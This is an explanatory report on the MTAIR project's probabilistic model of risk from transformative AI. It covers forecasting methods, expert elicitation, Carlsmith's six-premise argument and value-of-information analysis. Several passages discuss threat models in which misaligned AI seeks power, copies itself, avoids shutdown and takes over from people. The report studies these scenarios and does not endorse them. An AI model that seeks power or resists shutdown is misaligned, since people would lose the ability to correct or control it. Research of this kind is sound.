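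The team called its combination of methods "linear", which is ambiguous, but its account of the simulation shows that it meant a mixture, in which a Monte Carlo "dice roll" chooses the method for each run. With equal weights on three methods, each supplies the date in about a third of the runs. A mixture is the better choice because it preserves the disagreement between the methods.

Only the pathway method predicts which type of HLMI comes first, but later modules need the type as well as the date. The team asked readers how to supply the type in runs that use other methods.

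Mixing methods can also distort the estimated effect of a policy. Suppose a government slows hardware progress enough to delay every pathway by ten years. If half the runs use the pathway method and half use an outside view that counts years, only the first half change, and the average delay to HLMI is five years. That figure averages a ten-year estimate with results from a method that doesn't account for the policy, so it isn't anyone's estimate of the policy's effect.

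For the anchors, the team was less clear about what it meant by a linear combination. The differences there can be enormous. Suppose a user gives 90% of the weight to an anchor of 10³⁰ calculations and 10% to an evolution anchor of 10⁴⁵. There are three ways to combine them:

- Averaging the numbers themselves gives about 10⁴⁴, because the larger one swamps the other.
- Averaging the powers of ten gives about 10³¹·⁵.
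- Mixing the two gives a 90% chance of 10³⁰ and a 10% chance of 10⁴⁵.

At Cotra's growth rate, the first two answers are more than 20 years apart. The team planned to put a wide distribution around each anchor, which would represent uncertainty about that anchor but wouldn't determine how to combine the anchors.

### Evidence from the lack of disruption

After combining the methods, the model can make its adjustment against very short timelines, which treats the lack of disruption from AI so far as evidence that HLMI is not close. Suppose the combined forecast gives a 20% chance of HLMI within five years. A user thinks there would be a 20% chance of seeing so little disruption today if HLMI were that close, and an 80% chance if it weren't. The forecast then falls to about 6%:

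0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.06

A user who expects a discontinuity in AI research might raise the first of those chances from 20% to 60%, which brings the forecast back up to about 16%.

Lowering the chance of early HLMI because AI has caused little disruption is an evidential step in a forecast that otherwise describes how HLMI might come about. The lack of disruption doesn't itself delay HLMI. If a government banned companies from replacing office workers with AI, visible disruption would fall, but a user who then lowered the chance of early HLMI would be misreading the evidence. The adjustment may also count some evidence twice, because the method that extends automation trends already gives a later date when automation is slow. The observation also needs updating, since the disruption visible in 2021 is weak evidence of how close HLMI is now.

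Market prices can serve as similar evidence. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article about a later MTAIR model that also weighs inside against outside views, reports that workshop participants took market prices as a reason to doubt forecasts of near-term transformative AI, because the prices didn't seem to reflect such forecasts. But markets can also affect when HLMI arrives, because investors who expect it soon may pay for the computing that brings it closer.

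### Doubts about the model itself

The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", factors that a rational decision-maker should consider but that don't correspond to any particular question about AI. Examples included the reliability of long-term forecasting, expert estimates and the model's own structure, as well as biases and unknown unknowns. Doubts about structure are well founded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, notes that experts on catastrophic AI risk often dispute both the numbers in the scenarios and how the scenarios fit together.

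The team suggested that if long-term forecasting is unreliable, users should have less confidence in the model's conclusions. To turn this into a probability, a user also needs something to believe instead:

final probability = r × model's answer + (1 − r) × fallback answer

Here r is the user's trust in the model, and the remaining weight goes to a fallback estimate. If the model gives a 12% chance of catastrophe and r is 70%, a fallback of 1% lowers the result to 8.7%, but a fallback of 50% raises it to 23.4%. Distrusting a model is therefore no reason in itself to feel safer. The errors in Cotra's forecast, for example, had made HLMI look further away.

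A node for r would be most like the method nodes, but more unusual. It doesn't cause anything in the model, because improving the model doesn't change when HLMI arrives. It also differs from ordinary claims about AI, because r should change whenever someone corrects a mistake in another node, whereas editing the diagram doesn't affect whether the hard paths hypothesis is true. The model can't calculate r from its other nodes, since the result would be no more trustworthy than they are. Both r and the fallback have to come from outside the model.

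*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes meta-uncertainty as "second-order", meaning uncertainty about one's own probabilities. Someone might be torn between giving an event a 10% chance and a 50% chance. If a decision depends only on whether the event happens, they can use the average, 30%. The spread still shows how much new information might change their estimate.

When a catastrophe requires several steps, a spread of probabilities can be misleading. Suppose there are two steps, and a user thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the uncertainties about the two steps are independent, the four equally likely probabilities of catastrophe are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as if the user had entered 50% for each step, but their median is only 9%. The article warns that this lower median does not mean the risk is lower.

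However, general doubts about forecasting are unlikely to affect the two steps independently. If the user's estimates are either both too high or both too low, the only possible answers are 1% and 81%, and the average rises to 41%. A model needs arrows from the shared doubt to both steps to represent this. The later MTAIR model has no such arrows and treats the estimates as independent, although the article says they probably aren't.

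## How did the project seek numbers, and what did it get?

Most of the numbers MTAIR needed had to come from people's judgement. The team could look up past trends in the cost of computing, but not how likely a uniform neocortex would be in a world where improvements are easy, or how much weight the evolution anchor deserves. Such numbers usually come from elicitation, a structured way of drawing judgements from experts, and the team published a plan for it in 2021. Two years later, two of its members and a colleague published a smaller model with numbers based on experts' answers to someone else's questions.

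### Concepts before probabilities

Few of MTAIR's questions are like those forecasting projects often ask, which are concrete and will soon be answered by events. The team therefore wanted first to learn how experts thought about the subject as a whole and where their disagreements came from, rather than to find the "correct" answer to each question.

Some disagreements between experts are mainly about numbers, as when one gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and another is 90% sure that it won't arrive before 2050. Others are about how to picture the problem. One expert may think that AI will be aligned by default, and another that vanishingly few possible AIs are aligned. Averaging these two experts' probabilities of catastrophe would hide the reason they differ.

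Before asking for any numbers, the team wanted to be sure that every expert understood the question as the team did. One expert might expect HLMI in 2035, thinking of a machine that can write software, while another expects it in 2060, thinking of one that can also run a company. Their answers would differ by 25 years even if they agreed about every future event.

To find such differences, the team adapted pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. An expert groups movable cards, each with a term from AI or AI safety, in whatever way seems useful while talking through the reasons and doubts. The expert can add cards for missing terms and copy a card that belongs in several groups. The interviewer asks what the terms mean to the expert, how the groups are related, and whether other people would agree. Each session produces a final arrangement of the cards and notes, which the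 team planned to compare across experts.

For example, one expert might put "mesa-optimiser" with cards about training, and another with cards about agents and goals. The interviewer could then ask whether the second expert applies the word to any system that seems to pursue a goal, however it works inside. If so, the two experts need to agree on a definition before anyone compares their probabilities.

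The team had found no good way to summarise the results other than long qualitative discussions. A pile of cards also contains no arrows or probabilities, so someone would still have to turn it into part of the model.

A more recent survey included a quicker check of this kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers. The 272 experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Six people had first completed the whole survey while thinking aloud, and their comments led the organisers to revise the thresholds for outcome severity. That supports MTAIR's decision to start with the meaning of the questions. But thinking aloud over a finished questionnaire can mostly show which questions are unclear, whereas pile sorting might also show that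 the questions divide up the subject badly.

### Which experts to ask

The team thought the right experts depended on the question. People in AI safety and nearby fields could help with disputed definitions, while other questions called for machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. Some questions needed experts from several fields to find out whether those fields disagreed.

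Questions about mesa-optimisers were especially difficult. Researchers who aren't already worried about them may not know the term well enough to answer, so a survey would mostly collect the views of people who are worried. The organisers could describe such a system without the term, but they would have to choose one of the competing definitions.

The team also valued the judgement of leading researchers far more than that of people doing routine work in the same field, but leading researchers tend to have the least time for interviews. They may also be better at suggesting ways to think about a problem than at forecasting, where the team saw good reasons to think generalist forecasters have an advantage. It hoped to combine the two groups, for example by having experts propose ideas and forecasters supply probabilities.

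Later surveys have put the same questions to AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 round of a regular panel survey that included both groups and members of the public. The questions covered when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how AI will affect society by 2040. Asking the same questions shows where the groups differ, but it doesn't divide the work between them as MTAIR had suggested.

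### A different question for each kind of node

MTAIR's nodes stand for different kinds of things, so experts can't answer the same sort of question about all of them. The questions in this table are invented, but they are about real parts of the model.

| Kind of node | Question | Form of the answer | What could check it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state: a quantity | What will a fixed amount of computing cost in 2040? | A range of costs, with probabilities | The price in 2040 |
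| World state: an event | If HLMI arises and people can't correct its course, how likely is it that nobody has aligned it beforehand? | A conditional probability | Events, if both conditions occur |
| General hypothesis | How likely is it that environments which straightforwardly select for general intelligence are rare? | A credence, once "rare" has a definition | Perhaps research |
| Evidence | How likely is a uniform neocortex if improvements around HLMI are easy, and how likely if they are hard? | Two likelihoods, which needn't add up to 100% | Nothing directly |
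| Method | In how many of 100 simulation runs should the model use the pathway method? | A weight | Only the method's record on other questions |

An evidence node also needs a credence in the finding itself, since the neocortex may not be uniform.

A vague question can leave the modeller unsure which probability an expert has given. Suppose an interviewer asks how strongly a uniform neocortex supports easy improvements, and the expert answers "80%". They might mean that improvements are 80% likely to be easy if the neocortex is uniform, or that the neocortex is 80% likely to be uniform if improvements are easy. On the second reading, the modeller also needs the probability of a uniform neocortex if improvements are hard, and a starting probability that improvements are easy. If the first is 40% and the second is 20%, learning that the neocortex is uniform raises the probability of easy improvements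 from 20% to only 33%.

Professional survey organisers can make similar mistakes. In 2025, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a report on the survey presented some answers as probabilities of future scenarios, when the experts had predicted how other panel members would describe the state of AI in 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say it most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario. Someone could be 95% sure that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording.

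### How to record an expert's doubts

The team wanted experts to give both their probabilities and their confidence in them. Some of an expert's uncertainty might come from another variable in the model. For instance, an expert might expect faster hardware progress if AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI arrives, and slower progress otherwise. To use made-up numbers, they might expect the amount of computing a dollar buys to grow by 40% a year in the first case and 20% in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 30%, but entering only the average would leave out the link with economic growth. It would be better to show that link with an arrow from economic growth to hardware progress. The team planned to use answers like this to correct the diagram.

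The team expected to record remaining doubts as second-order probabilities, which are distributions over an expert's estimates. It also considered imprecise probabilities, which let an expert torn between 10% and 50% give that range without saying which values in it are more likely. The team leaned towards distributions because they were simpler and more useful for decisions. However, distributions require the expert to judge how likely each value in the range is, and the expert may have no basis for doing so.

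### What happened to the plan

When the team published its plan, David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were still developing the elicitation methods. They had tested the methods within the team but not with outside experts. Further steps depended on how readers responded.

Outsiders influenced the model's structure. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes the model as partly based on "engagement with experts", and the team treated comments on its forum posts as informal elicitation. But the expert interviews promised to the Long-Term Future Fund were to go further. They were to cover both the individual uncertainties and how they fit together, and the team was to publish the results.

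The team does not seem to have published any elicitation results from outside experts, or a version of the full 2021 model with numbers in it. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated page from Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, describes the quantitative phase as "now underway". It lists the people working on it as Aryeh Englander and two Lumina executives, chief technology officer Lonnie Chrisman and chief executive Max Henrion. By then the aim was to quantify "selected" forecasts, risks and scenarios rather than the whole map.

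Gruetzemacher continued to work on how to elicit structure. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the later thesis on building such models by machine, cites his 2022 comparison of full Bayesian networks with conditional trees. In a conditional tree, experts estimate how each of a few early events would change the probability of a final outcome. For example, they might estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 if an AI system has seized control of a government by 2030, and again if none has. The tree leaves out most of the dependencies in a Bayesian network but needs far fewer estimates. According to the chapter, McCaslin and colleagues found in 2024 that questions chosen this way were nine times as informative as standard questions on forecasting platforms.

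### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

In August 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander published *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, with an Analytica model that readers could run in a web browser. Martin and Englander had been on the original team, and the three described the work as part of MTAIR. They based the model on a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead of filling in the 2021 diagrams. Carlsmith had already broken the risk from power-seeking AI into a few steps and estimated each one. The model has about 150 objects, including variables and modules.

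Carlsmith's argument concerns "APS" systems, which combine advanced capabilities with the ability to plan and an awareness of their strategic situation. It has six premises, usually applied to the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes feasible to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that do but still seem useful, and people deploy misaligned ones anyway.
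4. The misaligned systems are capable of causing a large global catastrophe.
5. People fail to stop them from taking over completely.
6. The takeover destroys or severely limits humanity's potential.

Users give each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true, and the model multiplies the six:

P(existential catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Six answers of 60%, for example, give a result of 4.7%.

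Users can enter their own answers or choose those given by Carlsmith or by reviewers of his report. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had asked the reviewers for their estimates. So an MTAIR model finally included outside experts' probabilities, although the project hadn't elicited them and they concerned Carlsmith's premises rather than the project's own nodes.

Carlsmith's answers give a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, whose results differ very widely. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question.

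The third premise also mixed different kinds of claim. In a comment below the article, a member of the team described a workshop at which several people wanted to split it in two. One part would cover how hard it is to create aligned APS systems, and the other how likely people are to build misaligned ones. The first is close to a general hypothesis, while the second is a state of the world that regulators or companies could change. The participants also found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested more measurable skills, such as hacking or economic manipulation. The reviewers had supplied their numbers before the participants raised these problems.

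### How the model handles disagreement

The model can turn the differences between reviewers into second-order probabilities. For each premise, it fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the reviewers' odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% have log-odds of about −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Using log-odds keeps every simulated probability between 0% and 100%. Users can also apply the reviewers' spread to their own answers, but disagreement among several people isn't the same as one person's uncertainty, since a reviewer can be very sure of an answer that everyone else rejects.

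Multiplying the six fitted distributions produces a curve that is supposed to show what different experts would conclude. On it, half of them would put the risk below 1% and a tenth would put it above roughly 15%. That median is hard to reconcile with the 9.15% for the actual reviewers. The model draws each of the six answers independently, which can produce a gap like this.

Suppose there are two reviewers. One gives 90% for each of the six premises, which implies a risk of 53%, and the other gives 30% for each, which implies less than 0.1%. The average of their two conclusions is about 27%. If a computer instead picks each answer at random from either reviewer, there are 64 possible combinations, and only two match a reviewer's actual answers. The average falls to 4.7% and the median to about 2%. To avoid this, the model would have to keep each reviewer's six answers together, as it does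 when users select reviewers one at a time.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander were responding partly to Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, which had applied similar spreads to Carlsmith's premises and argued that people should move towards the lower end of their existing estimates. They found that widening the spread around Carlsmith's answers lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the average, so they warned against reading a lower median as a lower risk.

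They also showed that turning the argument round reverses the effect. Suppose a catastrophe will happen unless people solve both of two problems, and each problem is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of being solved. If the two chances are independent, the average risk is 75% but the median is 91%, so the median exaggerates the danger. Users could therefore make the risk look lower or higher just by changing how they phrase the premises.

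Bates also argued that funders should pay much more to find out whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one, an argument that depends on the spread rather than the median. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 41%, and a policy would remove it entirely but do as much harm as a 10% chance of catastrophe. At the average risk of 21%, the policy is worthwhile. Someone who knew which world they lived in would adopt it only in the high-risk one, which would reduce their expected loss from the equivalent of a 10% chance of catastrophe to 5.5%. The information would therefore be worth up to 4.5 percentage points.

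### Adding the outside view

Carlsmith's six steps supply the inside view. For the outside view, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* discusses five broader considerations:

- Humans displaced other species, and AI could displace humans in the same way.
- Earlier predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, partly because people underestimated how strongly others would respond to a threat.
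- It would be surprising if this century turned out to be the most important in history, although unusually fast economic growth may make that more believable.
- Long-range predictions that nobody can test along the way have a doubtful record.
- People have often overestimated how much a new technology would change society.

Users turn such considerations into numbers marked "Cr", for credence. A value of 0 means the considerations imply no risk, and 1 means they imply certain catastrophe. The article likens a credence to a likelihood and says some people might treat the two as synonyms, but they differ in a way that matters for arguments like these. A record of failed predictions, for example, might be very likely whether or not AI causes a catastrophe. Both likelihoods would then be high, but the record would barely change anyone's credence in catastrophe.

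The doubtful record of long-range predictions is mainly a reason to trust Carlsmith's detailed argument less, and doesn't directly imply any particular level of risk. It therefore belongs in a method node, and the model has weights for this purpose. The weight on the outside view is fixed at 1, and users choose the weight on the inside view. If the inside view gives 20% and the outside view 2%, a simple weighted average is 15.5% with an inside-view weight of 3 and 11% with a weight of 1. A user who distrusts long-range predictions might count that doubt twice by lowering both the outside-view credence and the weight on Carlsmith's argument. Workshop participants recommended equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the model's default setting did.

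The output for the inside view is labeled "Cr[Existential Catastrophe|World Model]". The vertical bar normally means "given that this is true", but here the number is what a user gets by applying Carlsmith's argument, no matter how much they doubt that the argument is a good guide.

The new diagrams are clearer than those of 2021 in one respect, because they separate the reasons behind an estimate from the calculation that follows. Some outside-view considerations appear in hatched nodes that contain no formula. Dashed arrows lead from these nodes to the user's inputs, to show that people should think about the considerations even though the computer won't use them. However, the diagrams don't distinguish causal arrows from evidential ones.

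### Detailed questions or a direct one?

All this work assumes that experts give better answers when someone breaks the question into parts. This assumption came up in a 2026 exchange about SaferAI, an organisation that builds numerical models of AI risks. SaferAI had published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each dividing an attack into steps.

For one of these, an attack on a small business, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for the steps. A typical question was how likely a certain type of attacker would be to complete a particular step against a particular target, using an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, upper and lower limits, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. The experts then discussed their answers with the help of superforecasters and estimated again. The exercise took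 eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI used language models to produce estimates for the other scenarios.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suspected it would be better to describe the AI model to the experts and ask how much damage it would do in a year. Experts may know far more about the model than its test scores show. They can also allow for reactions that a chain of fixed steps leaves out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks become profitable. Roger still wanted the experts to explain their forecasts, with rough calculations where useful, so others could check them.

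Jakub Krys replied for SaferAI that experts had found narrower questions easier to think about and agree on. If asked only for the total damage, they might each imagine a different attack without realising it. Detailed answers also show where the risk comes from, so defenders can decide which step of an attack to make harder. But Krys was unsure whether the better answers outweighed the errors introduced by combining them in a model.

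Roger didn't think easier agreement was a good reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers have settled that disagreement for them.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000, causing $1 million in damage. Two experts agree that AI will raise the success rate to 4%, so a model with a fixed number of attacks predicts $2 million in damage. But one expert thinks easier profits will triple the number of attacks, bringing the damage to $6 million. The other expects better defences to halve the number of attacks, keeping the damage at $1 million. Neither expert therefore believes the model's total, although both accept the success rate used to calculate it. Krys agreed that fixed attack numbers were a serious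 weakness, but saw this as a fault in the model rather than in how experts were asked.

Neither Krys nor Roger had a direct test. Krys relied on comments from SaferAI's experts and on a textbook that cites three studies, from 1988, 1994 and 1996, as evidence that detailed questions lead to better estimates. Krys acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to models like these. Roger argued from what the models left out.

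Other forecasting research gives each side some support. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that superforecasters and specialists in a 2022 tournament agreed on many numerical predictions about AI but remained far apart on the risk of catastrophe. That fits Roger's point that agreement on narrow questions can leave the main disagreement unresolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in which sceptical and concerned people examined their disagreement together. It reports that the gap between their views on existential catastrophe, roughly 20 percentage points, narrowed by about one point.

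The same project also shows how much the answers to a direct question depend on its wording. When it asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so the two groups would have seemed fairly close to anyone who asked only that question.

MTAIR could not have afforded detailed elicitation for the whole map. Its $80,000 grant would have paid for eight exercises like SaferAI's, with nothing left for the team. Asking experts a direct question costs little, but the answer can't show which crux an expert's view depends on, and the map was meant to find cruxes.

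SaferAI hopes to use both methods eventually and to check the detailed estimates against the direct ones. The check would be most useful when both estimates come from the same expert. Suppose an expert's answers to Carlsmith's six questions multiply to 5%, but they put the overall risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 20%. An interviewer could ask whether they had thought of a route to catastrophe that the six premises leave out or had misunderstood one of the premises.

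## What could analysts and decision-makers do with the model, and what could they not?

The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, offered the model for "exploration, planning, and/or decision support" and expressed the hope that it would also improve debate. A diagram doesn't need probabilities or a particular kind of arrow to help someone understand why two researchers disagree, but to help someone decide whether to fund a research programme, it has to show what the money would change.

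### Locating disagreement

People can find where they disagree without putting numbers on the nodes, but they all need to understand the nodes in the same way. For example, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the public views of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson, and the views of a generic sceptic, as answers to four questions about what happens around and after HLMI's arrival.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
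|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will capabilities jump around HLMI, without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings along the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year along the way | It doubles every few weeks or months | It doubles every few years, or more slowly |
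| Will HLMI be distributed among many projects? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, so they would gain little by arguing about whether one will happen. They disagree about whether capabilities will jump and whether HLMI will be widely distributed, but these may be the same disagreement. In the model, a jump makes it very likely that HLMI starts out concentrated, because one project will presumably get there first. If Christiano came to expect a jump, the answer in the last row might well change too.

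Hanson and the sceptic agree on all three yes-or-no questions but expect very different futures, so a map with only yes-or-no nodes would not have shown how their views differ. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while one that doubles every five years grows by 15%.

Analysts can also use the map to decide what to ask next. Anyone who expects HLMI but no explosion must reject at least one condition on each route, software and hardware, so a critic of Hanson could ask which conditions he rejects.

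This works best for people who have published their views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which asked AI safety experts about their overall picture of the risk, mentions MTAIR as a way to learn such views from the literature, but adds that many opinions exist only in people's heads and lunch conversations. Its respondents also disagreed with standard views more often than its author had expected.

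People in a dispute don't always agree on what it is about. The MTAIR team found this when it tried to model the value of "highly reliable agent designs", a theoretical research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The attempt led to a separate post with three possible accounts of the central dispute. Readers didn't settle on one, so the team used a simpler set of nodes about whether the research was possible, how hard it was, and whether it would be ready in time.

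Because MTAIR's arrows are unmarked, two users who disagree about one could be arguing about whether one thing causes another, or only about whether it is evidence for the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the premises behind differing opinions about AI risk by type. For existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of the premises at the root of a disagreement, compared with 29% of premises overall. Factual claims made up 19% of the root premises and 39% overall. If causal claims account for so much of the disagreement, users need to know which arrows are causal.

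### Forecasting and sensitivity analysis

Forecasting requires a probability for every node, but backwards arrows don't make the forecast worse. MTAIR's structure suits this task fairly well, apart from missing arrows like the one from project budgets to breakthroughs. It mainly lacks numbers. In 2021, a team member told a reader that the project had built a dashboard where users could enter their own values and see the results change, but the team was saving it for the second phase. Another reader asked whether the model was available and was told that it was available privately. Most people therefore had an outline of a forecast but couldn't run the model.

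The team hoped that even users who didn't trust the final probabilities would run sensitivity analyses, varying one input at a time to see how much the output changes. For example, a user could see how the benefit of an alignment strategy changes if hardware progress speeds up.

The result is easy to misread when the inputs are of different kinds. Suppose a user's overall risk of catastrophe is 10%. The user gives the hard paths hypothesis a 50% chance, with a risk of 6% if it is true and 14% if it is false. The user also gives a race between governments a 30% chance, with a risk of 17% if there is a race and 7% if there isn't. The two inputs change the risk by similar amounts, eight and ten percentage points, but diplomats can affect only the race. If they reduce its chance from 30% to 20%, and the arrow from race to risk is causal, the overall risk falls to 9%. Research on the hard paths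 hypothesis could show that the risk is 6% or 14%, but it would make the world safer only if somebody acted on the result.

Method nodes add a third kind of result. If the estimated risk changes greatly when a user moves weight from one forecasting method to another, the methods disagree. That is useful to know, but it doesn't identify anything to change in the world or any particular fact to look up.

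The range of values a user tries also affects which inputs seem important. Cotra's main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, but a user who had tried only values close to Cotra's estimate might have concluded that this input had little effect.

### The value of finding out

Sensitivity analysis doesn't show whether it is worth paying to learn the answer to a question. That depends on how likely each answer is and whether it would change what someone does:

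value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E(V | s, do(a)) − maxₐ E(V | do(a))

Here s is a possible answer, a is an action, and V is the value of the outcome. The formula takes the expected value of choosing the best action after learning the answer and subtracts the expected value of choosing without knowing it.

In the earlier example, the grant-maker would choose the project worth 4 either way, but would switch to the one that prepares for a discontinuity if the timeline turned out to be short. A short timeline has a 40% chance and would raise the expected value to 4.42, so learning the timeline first is worth about 0.17:

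0.4 × 4.42 + 0.6 × 4 − 4 = 0.17

If the project worth 4 were worth 5 instead, the grant-maker would choose it whatever the timeline, and the information would be worth nothing.

The formula combines observing with acting. MTAIR's evidential arrows can help with observing, such as estimating how learning that the timeline is short changes the chance of a discontinuity. Estimating the effects of each action requires causal arrows, and somebody also has to say how valuable each outcome is.

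*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses "value of information" in a simpler sense that doesn't involve a decision. Its measure is based on how much a person can expect the answer to a question to change their probability of some later outcome. In the grant-maker's case, learning the timeline would change the probability of a discontinuity from 26% to either 38% or 18%. The average change is 9.6 percentage points, whether or not the grant-maker would do anything differently.

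Researchers interviewed 24 people and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among the questions the researchers compared with popular ones from forecasting platforms, the most informative was about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectively. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, which is the value of knowing whether the extinction will happen. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

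The Forecasting Research Institute used similar measures in an adversarial collaboration to look for cruxes between people who strongly disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project's 22 participants, half of them sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half domain experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

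The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between the groups, which is more than 20 percentage points, by about one point. This figure is a forecast for 2030 and doesn't measure how much the groups converged during the project.

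The best questions also differed between the groups. The concerned participants' views depended more on progress in alignment, while the sceptics' depended more on lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Neither group's views depended much on AI's near-term economic effects or on many of the capabilities people usually discuss. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans on more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

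The participants disagreed partly about how to reason. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust as a guide to the future. In MTAIR, this disagreement belongs in a method node, and no single event by 2030 is likely to settle it. Analysts can record such disagreements on a map, but the collaboration's results give little reason to expect that identifying them will lead to agreement.

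### Updating on events

The model was published in 2021 and needs regular updating. One of its nodes represents whether human-level scores on current benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, would amount to HLMI. If the answer is yes, the model gives more weight to the anchor that extends the trend in scores.

"Current" originally meant 2021. AI systems have since reached human level on many of the tests researchers used then, and by the end of 2026 they had largely solved many that were still hard in 2025. The first systems to match people on the older tests fell short of doing almost all the information-processing work that people do, so the answer for those tests is "no", but people have to ask the question again for the tests of 2025 and 2026. High scores on harder tests are better evidence of broad ability, but someone would still have to compare the scores with how well the systems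 do people's jobs or how quickly they can learn those jobs.

A "no" could move the forecast date for HLMI either way, depending on the user's other estimates. Suppose that in 2021 a user gave this node a 30% chance of being true, and thought there was a 50% chance that small gains in intelligence are easy around HLMI. The first probability should now be close to zero for the original tests. If such rapid progress on tests was twice as likely in a world where gains are easy, the second should rise to 67%. The first change gives less weight to extending the trend in scores, and the second gives more weight to the anchors that require less computing. Benchmark scores don't directly show whether HLMI will be corrigible or seek influence.

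The user has to enter both changes by hand, because Analytica calculates only in the direction of the arrows. If an event has its own node further down the graph, the user can instead run the simulation many times and keep only the runs in which the event happens, though this is laborious. For example, if the arrow runs from storm to barometer, about 2,400 of 10,000 simulated days should have a low reading. About 1,600 of those will be stormy, which gives the correct 67%.

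Few of MTAIR's nodes describe events that people could use in this way. McCaslin and colleagues wrote questions with much more specific conditions. One would count as "yes" if, among other possibilities, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. The node "Misaligned HLMI" has no such test, and by the time everyone agreed it was true, it might be too late to use the information.

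### Comparing policies

To compare policies, a user needs causal arrows all the way from the decision to the outcome. The part of MTAIR on safety research comes closest to providing them. Its most detailed example is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, a person works through hard problems with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. Developers train a new assistant to reproduce the results more quickly, then repeat the process.

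For "IDA research successful" to be "yes", three things must hold:

1. The research is ready before HLMI arrives.
2. Systems built this way can compete with other HLMI on training cost, running cost and ability.
3. Any system that does perfectly at its training objective at least tries to do what its overseers want.

If the research succeeds, the model treats HLMI as corrigible, which makes course correction easier and misaligned HLMI less likely.

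Suppose a grant raises the chance that the research is ready in time from 30% to 40%. The second condition has a 50% chance if the first holds, and the third has a 40% chance if both do. If the research fails, HLMI still has a 20% chance of being corrigible for some other reason. Finally, HLMI ends up misaligned in 10% of cases if it is corrigible and 50% if it isn't. With these invented numbers, the grant has the following effects:

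| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Research is ready in time | 30% | 40% |
| Research succeeds | 6% | 8% |
| HLMI is corrigible | 24.8% | 26.4% |
| HLMI is misaligned | 40.1% | 39.4% |

A ten-point improvement at the start becomes about 0.6 points at the end. That might still be well worth the money, but only if each step is causal. The grant can affect the first condition. Engineers may be able to improve the second, although it depends partly on a general claim that a team of aligned agents can reach any level of ability. The third is a general claim about what the training objective rewards, and a grant to carry out the existing plan can't make it true.

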